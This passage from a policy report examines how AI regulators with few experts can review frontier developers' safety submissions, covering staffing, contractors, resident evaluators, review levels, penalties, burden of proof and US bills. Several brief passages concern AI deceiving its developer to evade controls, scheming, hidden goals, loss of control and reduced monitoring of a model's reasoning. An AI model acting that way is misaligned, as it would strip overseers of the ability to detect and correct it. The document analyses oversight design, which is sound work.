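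AISI also gained more freedom over whom it hires and how quickly. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that the institute asked the commission in 2024 for help recruiting people whom many other employers wanted. The commission can exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. AISI's head of testing, for example, received a 24-month appointment under such an exception, according to the commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025). However, expertise may leave after two years, and an agency that hires without open competition can more easily favour people it already knows.

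The EU AI Office has had less flexibility in hiring. Transformer's autumn 2025 account describes rigid pay scales, a months-long process, and candidates who took other jobs while they waited. At least two of the Office's staff moved to AISI that year. Requiring EU citizenship shrinks an already small pool of candidates. Relaxing a nationality rule costs a government almost no money, although security clearance would still exclude some people. AISI's clearance, for example, normally requires five years' residence in the UK.

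### Borrowed staff and contractors

Secondments, or temporary loans of staff, can fill gaps faster than recruitment. IFP suggests that the US centre borrow people from other agencies, or from universities and other outside bodies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but regards this as a stopgap. A borrowed biologist could be very useful to an agency that has none. But if a developer lends the person and continues to pay their salary, they have the same conflict of interest as an auditor whom the developer pays.

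Contractors can build tests that an agency lacks the staff to develop. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI. Each question has both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, and the best answered roughly 67 per cent correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject, and a Scale executive told FedScoop that the government must interpret the results and make the policy decisions.

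That division works only if someone in the government can tell whether 67 per cent is dangerous. DualChem alone cannot establish how closely a model's ability to answer chemistry questions is related to its ability to help a novice make a weapon. The agency also has to investigate the contractor's interests. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in June 2025, after the partnership with the US centre began. An intelligent customer would have a second team check how the test treats Meta's models, although the purchase does not mean that the test is biased.

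### Sharing tests between countries

Much of the work of testing a model is the same in every country. According to a ministerial answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2026), the UK has cooperation agreements with the US centre and Singapore's institute and coordinates an international network of government testers. Several national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, so one country can rerun another's test without rebuilding it.

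Sharing could also combine one body's expertise with another's powers. The AI Office is allowed to appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, so it could in principle use people trained at AISI for a test that AISI has no power to demand. Developers would object to sending trade secrets to another government, and the two bodies would probably need a formal confidentiality agreement. The White House's request in September is a warning that political disputes can interrupt such cooperation. A country that relies on another's tests should keep enough expertise to notice when the results stop arriving or become less detailed.

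### Evaluators inside companies

A regulator can also station its own staff at a developer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. They can walk around the plant, read internal records and attend meetings without waiting for the company to send a report. The commission has traditionally moved them after at most seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

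A government evaluator based at an AI company could see failed tests that don't appear in the company's safety submission, and could check that the company tested the version it plans to release. The evaluator could also monitor models the company uses internally before selling them. Placing two evaluators at each of five developers would take only ten people, so this may be one of the cheapest ways for a small agency to narrow the gap between what it knows and what the companies know.

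But evaluators have to understand the significance of what they see. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had resident inspectors at the plant, and its staff had seen signs of the leak but had not grasped how serious it was. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the commission should have identified the corrosion. An AI agency would therefore need specialists at headquarters who could help interpret puzzling results, and its resident evaluators would need a legal right to send them those results.

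### AI tools for reviewers

AI tools could help a small staff read long submissions, but the FDA's early experience with them was mixed. In June 2025 it introduced an assistant called Elsa for all its employees, after reporting that a pilot had cut some review tasks from days to minutes. In July, current and former employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies, although it was useful for meeting notes and emails. Neither the agency's claim nor the complaints showed how often Elsa was wrong. Newer models are much more capable, but an agency still has to measure their errors on its own documents. Reviewers may save little time if they have to check every citation, but without any checks they may rely on an invented study.

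Asking an AI tool for objections is safer, because a reviewer can discard any that turn out to be wrong. *CoDefeater* (Gohar et al., 2024) tested this on safety cases for two engineered systems. The language models found known objections, called defeaters, and suggested plausible new ones. The results are encouraging, but the sample was small and neither system was a frontier model.

Sorting the objections may then take most of the time. If a tool lists 100 possible defeaters and ten are serious, an official who needs half an hour to check each one will spend 50 hours finding those ten. The official also needs enough expertise to recognise them. An agency can test a tool beforehand by inserting known flaws into an old submission and counting how many the tool finds. It should repeat the test whenever the tool changes.

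Comparing the findings of two tools gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one finds 12 serious flaws and the other finds 10, with six in common. The second tool found half of the first tool's flaws, so it may have found about half of all the flaws, which would make 20 in total. Together the tools found 16, so about four remain. This assumes that the tools miss flaws independently. Language models often learn from similar data and miss the same flaws, so more than four probably remain.

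### When the developer supplies the tool

An agency that regulates AI may find that the best AI assistant for its review comes from the company whose submission it is reviewing. Unless the agency runs the assistant on computers it controls, the company might see the officials' questions and learn which claims they doubt. The company could also change the assistant or cut off access during the review.

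The assistant's judgement may be a problem too. If the developer used the same model to draft the submission, the model may overlook the same gaps when it reviews the text. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models tended to score their own writing above other writing that people considered equally good. If the submission argues that a model has no hidden goals, an official who asks that model to check the argument is already assuming it can be trusted.

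An agency can avoid some of these problems by running an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers. This keeps its questions private, but the model may be weaker than the developer's. The agency can also give the submission to models from two rival companies and have a person examine the points where the models disagree. Both models may make the same mistake, so a person should also check the evidence for the claims the decision depends on. The agency should record which tool it used for each part of the review, so that it can recheck that work if someone later finds a fault in the tool.

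## How much can be checked and what to do about the rest

Even an agency with specialists, outside auditors and AI tools will check only part of what developers send it. Officials have to decide how deeply to examine each submission, and legislators have to decide what happens when a claim goes unchecked.

### Six levels of scrutiny

Suppose again that a developer claims its model gives novices no meaningful help in making a biological weapon. A reviewer can examine that claim at six levels, listed from least to most effort. The effort shown is a rough estimate for one area of risk.

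| Level | What the reviewer does | Effort | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Looks for every section and test the rules require | Hours | Following a checklist |
| Internal consistency | Compares the definitions, numbers and conclusions with one another | Days | Careful reading, basic statistics |
| Independent hazard list | Lists possible harms before reading the developer's list, then compares the two | A week or two | Safety engineering, some biology |
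| Audit of selected evidence | Traces a few results back to the original records | Weeks | Biology, software |
| Replication | Runs a test again on the same version of the model | Weeks or months | Machine learning, plus computing power |
| Independently built case | Gathers new evidence and reaches a separate conclusion about the danger | Many months | All of the above |

A consistency check might reveal that the developer tested one version of the model and plans to sell another. An independent hazard list might help the reviewer notice that the developer considered only novices, although the model could also help a trained biologist who lacks one particular skill. An audit of the records might show that the developer counted refusals as wrong answers.

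The levels are ordered by cost, but a more expensive level is not always more useful. Replicating a badly chosen test only reproduces its misleading score, whereas a hazard list might show within a week that the test was badly chosen. An agency with little money should therefore apply the three cheapest levels to every submission and choose carefully where to go further.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends judging how critical a system is by how severe the harm could be, how many people or systems are exposed to it, and how easily someone could step in to control it. The result is then compared with the rigour of the developer's work. Car makers use a similar method to decide how thoroughly to test a part. An official can apply the paper's method without running a model, because exposure depends mostly on who will use the system and for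 what.

### How many submissions an office can review

Suppose an office has 40 reviewers, about as many people as the EU's AI safety unit, and they spend half their time on submissions. That gives it 40 × ½ × 12 = 240 person-months a year. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, so the office could do about 60 reviews of that size a year.

However, that review covered one area of risk and went through one round. If a submission covers five areas, and each needs three rounds because the developer replies and the reviewers have to examine the reply, the review takes 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 person-months. The office can handle only four such submissions a year. Later rounds may be quicker, but even if the second and third take one person-month each per area, the office can handle only eight submissions a year.

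If 20 submissions arrive in a year, the office could instead give each one a full three-round review in a single area, which would use all 240 person-months. It should choose the area after the developer has filed, so the developer cannot focus its effort on the part that reviewers will read. A flaw confined to one area would have a one in five chance of facing a full review.

### What a clearance is worth

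As a second example, about review quality, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 submissions are seriously flawed and that reviewers wrongly stop 5 per cent of the 900 sound ones.

| | Reviewer catches 30% of flaws | Reviewer catches 80% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Sound submissions passed | 855 | 855 |
| Flawed submissions passed | 70 | 20 |
| Flawed share of those passed | 7.6% | 2.3% |
| Sound share of those stopped | 60% | 36% |

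Ten per cent of all submissions are flawed. Among those the weaker reviewer approves, 7.6 per cent are still flawed, so the public learns little from an approval. Most of the weaker reviewer's refusals are also mistaken, which would give developers a fair complaint and ministers a reason to overrule the agency.

Nobody knows the true rates for AI submissions. An agency can estimate what share of flaws its reviewers or an AI tool would catch by planting some and counting how many are found, but planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

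### When spot checks deter

An agency that checks only a sample of submissions can still influence the ones it never examines, if developers fear being caught. A developer that cares only about money will be honest if the chance of being caught times the penalty is greater than what it gains by cheating.

Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by hiding a bad result and releasing its model on schedule. If the agency has a 20 per cent chance of finding the result, the penalty has to exceed $250 million.

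EU fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with revenue of $10 billion could face a fine of up to $300 million. If it has a 20 per cent chance of being fined, the expected fine is $60 million, just enough to deter it. If it expects the Commission to impose only half the maximum, the expected fine falls to $30 million and the developer gains by hiding the result.

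California's SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation, which would not deter this developer even if it were certain to be caught. At a 20 per cent chance of detection, the state would have to prove more than 250 separate violations to deter it. The real chance is probably lower, since the office that receives the reports has no power to demand the data behind them.

A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would fine a developer at least $1 million for each day it deployed an advanced system without complying with a federal testing programme, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. In the example, the minimum fine would deter concealment only if the developer expected the violation to last more than 250 days.

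A company that hides a bad result also risks lawsuits, lost customers and the withdrawal of its model, so these calculations understate the deterrent. But they show that a small fine cannot make up for rare checks. An agency that cannot raise the fine can still raise the chance of detection, and doubling that chance halves the penalty needed to deter a company.

### Who bears the burden of proof

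After a review, an official may still be unable to tell whether a model is dangerous. The developer can then release the model if the law requires the regulator to prove danger, but not if the developer must first prove the model is safe. An agency with few experts will often be unsure, so the burden of proof may affect its decisions more than anything its reviewers do.

Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026, officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. An official who suspected such a danger but could not show that it was imminent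 would have to let the model through.

Anthropic called the proposals sensible policies that it had advocated since June. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder than before to stop a dangerous model. A high threshold protects developers from officials who act on a vague fear or a political grudge, but a legislature can provide that protection in other ways, such as requiring officials to give written reasons and letting courts review them quickly.

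A legislature can also split the burden of proof between the developer and the regulator. The developer would first have to produce specified evidence. If it did, the regulator would need a reasoned objection to stop the release. An official with little expertise could then reject a submission that lacked this evidence without proving anything about the model.

### Silence at a deadline

Deadlines can shift the burden without anyone saying so if silence counts as approval, as it did under the 1938 US drug law and the original chemicals law. In the illustration above, an office with 20 submissions and time for four full reviews would approve the other 16 by default. If silence meant refusal, those 16 would wait, whether or not they were safe.

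A deadline is still useful, because without one an agency can avoid a hard decision indefinitely. But the record of drug approvals suggests that officials who run out of time with questions unanswered make worse decisions. A legislature could count the deadline from the day the submission is complete and let the agency extend it once if it publishes its reasons. If the agency still had not decided by the extended deadline, the law could allow a limited release instead of a full one.

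### Staged release and expiry

A limited release can help an agency find harms that are too rare for testing to catch reliably. Suppose a model causes a certain kind of harm once in every 100,000 uses. A red team that makes 300 attempts has about a 0.3 per cent chance of seeing it. If a first group of customers uses the model a million times and someone monitors the results, the agency can expect about ten cases.

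President Trump's executive order of June 2026 includes a voluntary version of this. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers can give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected "trusted partners". Those partners are a poor sample for detecting misuse, since criminals will not be among them, but an agency can learn more from them about accidents and unreliable behaviour.

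Staged release also depends on the developer being able to withdraw the model, which it cannot do once it has published the weights. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that open-weight models are easy to adopt and difficult to control. An agency can reasonably demand much stronger evidence before a developer publishes weights than before it runs a trial with customers whose access it can cut off.

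Any approval should also include conditions that would end it. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case pointed out that some abilities that would undermine a safety claim, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, also make the product more useful, so the developer is working to increase them. The reviewers recommend that a safety case list behaviours that would invalidate it if observed. A clerk can later check whether anyone has reported them.

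### Correcting the record

A developer may file an honest report and discover a month later that a test was faulty. OpenAI and Anthropic have both amended such reports, but a developer that cares less about its reputation might keep quiet.

A legal duty to correct a submission would make that silence a violation even if the original error was innocent. It would also suit an agency with few experts, because an investigator could show that the company knew about the error and told nobody, perhaps from its emails alone, without having to prove that the science was wrong. The duty needs a short deadline, and its enforcement needs to be lenient toward companies that correct errors promptly, or the company's staff may avoid looking for mistakes.

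Incident reports cover failures in the real world. A summary of the July version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills before Congress, lists four kinds of critical safety incident: theft of a model's weights or unauthorised access to them, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)). Deception counts only if it happens outside a designed test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Excluding designed tests is sensible, because otherwise every successful red-team test might trigger a report. But an agent that breaks out of a test and attacks real computers should count as a loss of control, and a regulator would need to make sure that developers read the term that way.

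The most serious incidents may happen before a model is released. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations complained in a September letter to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models (ARI, 2026). A duty that starts at release would miss these cases.

Whistleblowers can report what a company leaves out. In the earlier example, if protected employees raised the chance of detection from 20 to 40 per cent, the fine needed to deter concealment would fall from $250 million to $125 million. The July FRONTIER text gave employees no way to report a violation of its rules, according to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Employees also need permission to share confidential evidence with the regulator, because an official who cannot test the model will find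 a document more useful than a general warning.

### Proposals in the United States

By early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

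In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined another plan in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". The plan goes further than the draft bill his company had circulated.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company | Outside testers and evaluators inside the company |
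| Main control | Government can block dangerous models | Developer needs approval before release | Model must meet federal standards, and government can block release | Government can block risky training |
| Likely result if officials cannot tell whether the model is dangerous | Release goes ahead | Release waits | Depends on the standards | Training goes ahead |

The last row is an inference from the main control in each proposal, and the details could change it. For example, a licensing law such as MONITOR could still treat an application as approved if the regulator misses a deadline.

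The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so a verifier might have to judge a company largely against the company's own framework. An earlier version, from July, also gave the new regulator a lot of work with little support. It set 180-day deadlines for three sets of rules, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill established the office responsible in a single line of the definitions.

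Supporters of private verifiers argue that the science is too immature for the government to run the tests itself. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece about the draft that preceded FRONTIER, says that nobody can yet tell when testers have done enough to call a system safe. This uncertainty is a good reason for several groups to develop methods, but it would also make it hard for the government to judge which verifiers are competent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on another proposed framework, says that government assessment could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier developers.

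SAFE AI takes that approach. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so they could start work before a formal submission arrived. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which would discourage carelessness even where no official had checked.

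Most of SAFE AI's measures would not begin for 18 months, which is its main weakness. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. But *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes these as powers to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", so the government would probably have to demonstrate the danger.

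Amodei's plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A fixed wait helps reviewers whatever their level of skill. The office with 240 person-months a year would have 40 to 60 person-months in that time, barely enough for one full review if it did nothing else.

None of the three congressional proposals would override stronger state laws. But the draft that preceded FRONTIER would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

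Meanwhile, the White House has gained some control over releases without a new statute. The June order rules out mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's review of new models is voluntary in name only. Also in June, the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, forcing Anthropic to withdraw them from public access. The text of the review framework was still secret in mid-October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect turn this practice into law. A law would at least let developers and the public see who has to prove what.

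### The cost of delay

Opponents of pre-release review object that every week of waiting withholds a useful product. Delaying a better model may hurt hospitals, researchers and security teams. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, warn that even a 30-day federal review could delay businesses that rely on new models. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* in Tom's Hardware.

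Delay could also make people less safe. If a model can find software flaws, defenders who have to wait for it will take longer to fix them. Some customers may turn to a foreign open-weight model that has weaker safeguards and that the regulator cannot withdraw.

The burden is heavier for small companies. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and has $60 million in the bank would run out of money during a seven-month queue, while a large developer can keep selling its previous model. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". A law can limit the burden on small companies by covering only the most capable models and setting fees by revenue.

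The objection is weakest against the quick checks, which take days and can run while the developer finishes its own tests. It is much stronger against a full review of every model by an office that can complete only four reviews a year. Putting evaluators inside companies would shorten the wait after filing but would not reduce the amount of work.

### False assurance

Other critics worry that a weak review is worse than none. Suppose a hospital runs unreviewed models only on isolated computers, which halves the chance that a flawed model does harm. If 10 per cent of models are flawed, the hospital faces the same risk as if 5 per cent were flawed and it did not isolate them. Now suppose it stops isolating models once the agency has cleared them. With the weaker reviewer in the earlier illustration, 7.6 per cent of cleared models are flawed, so the review has made the hospital less safe. With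 the stronger reviewer the figure is 2.3 per cent, and the hospital is safer than it was with isolation and no review.

A clearance may also hide how much of the decision the developer made. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives the example of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that monitoring the model's written reasoning was harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on its judgement that the model was well aligned, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. That was a decision about how much risk to take, but it appeared among test results in a technical document.

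Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where developers have to make such choices, and require each company to state what it chose and why. Officials could then compare companies and question the outliers, which takes less technical skill than judging each choice on its own. A company could still give a plausible reason for a bad choice, so the list would help officials ask better questions but wouldn't show them whether the answers were right.

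An agency can reduce false assurance by describing its decision exactly. It could state that reviewers examined two of five areas of risk, repeated one test and found no reason to object, rather than announce that the model is safe. The hospital would then know to keep its precautions for the other three areas. The law should also keep the developer liable for harm after the agency clears a model. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm, with no blanket protection from lawsuits, gives a developer's other duties consequences.
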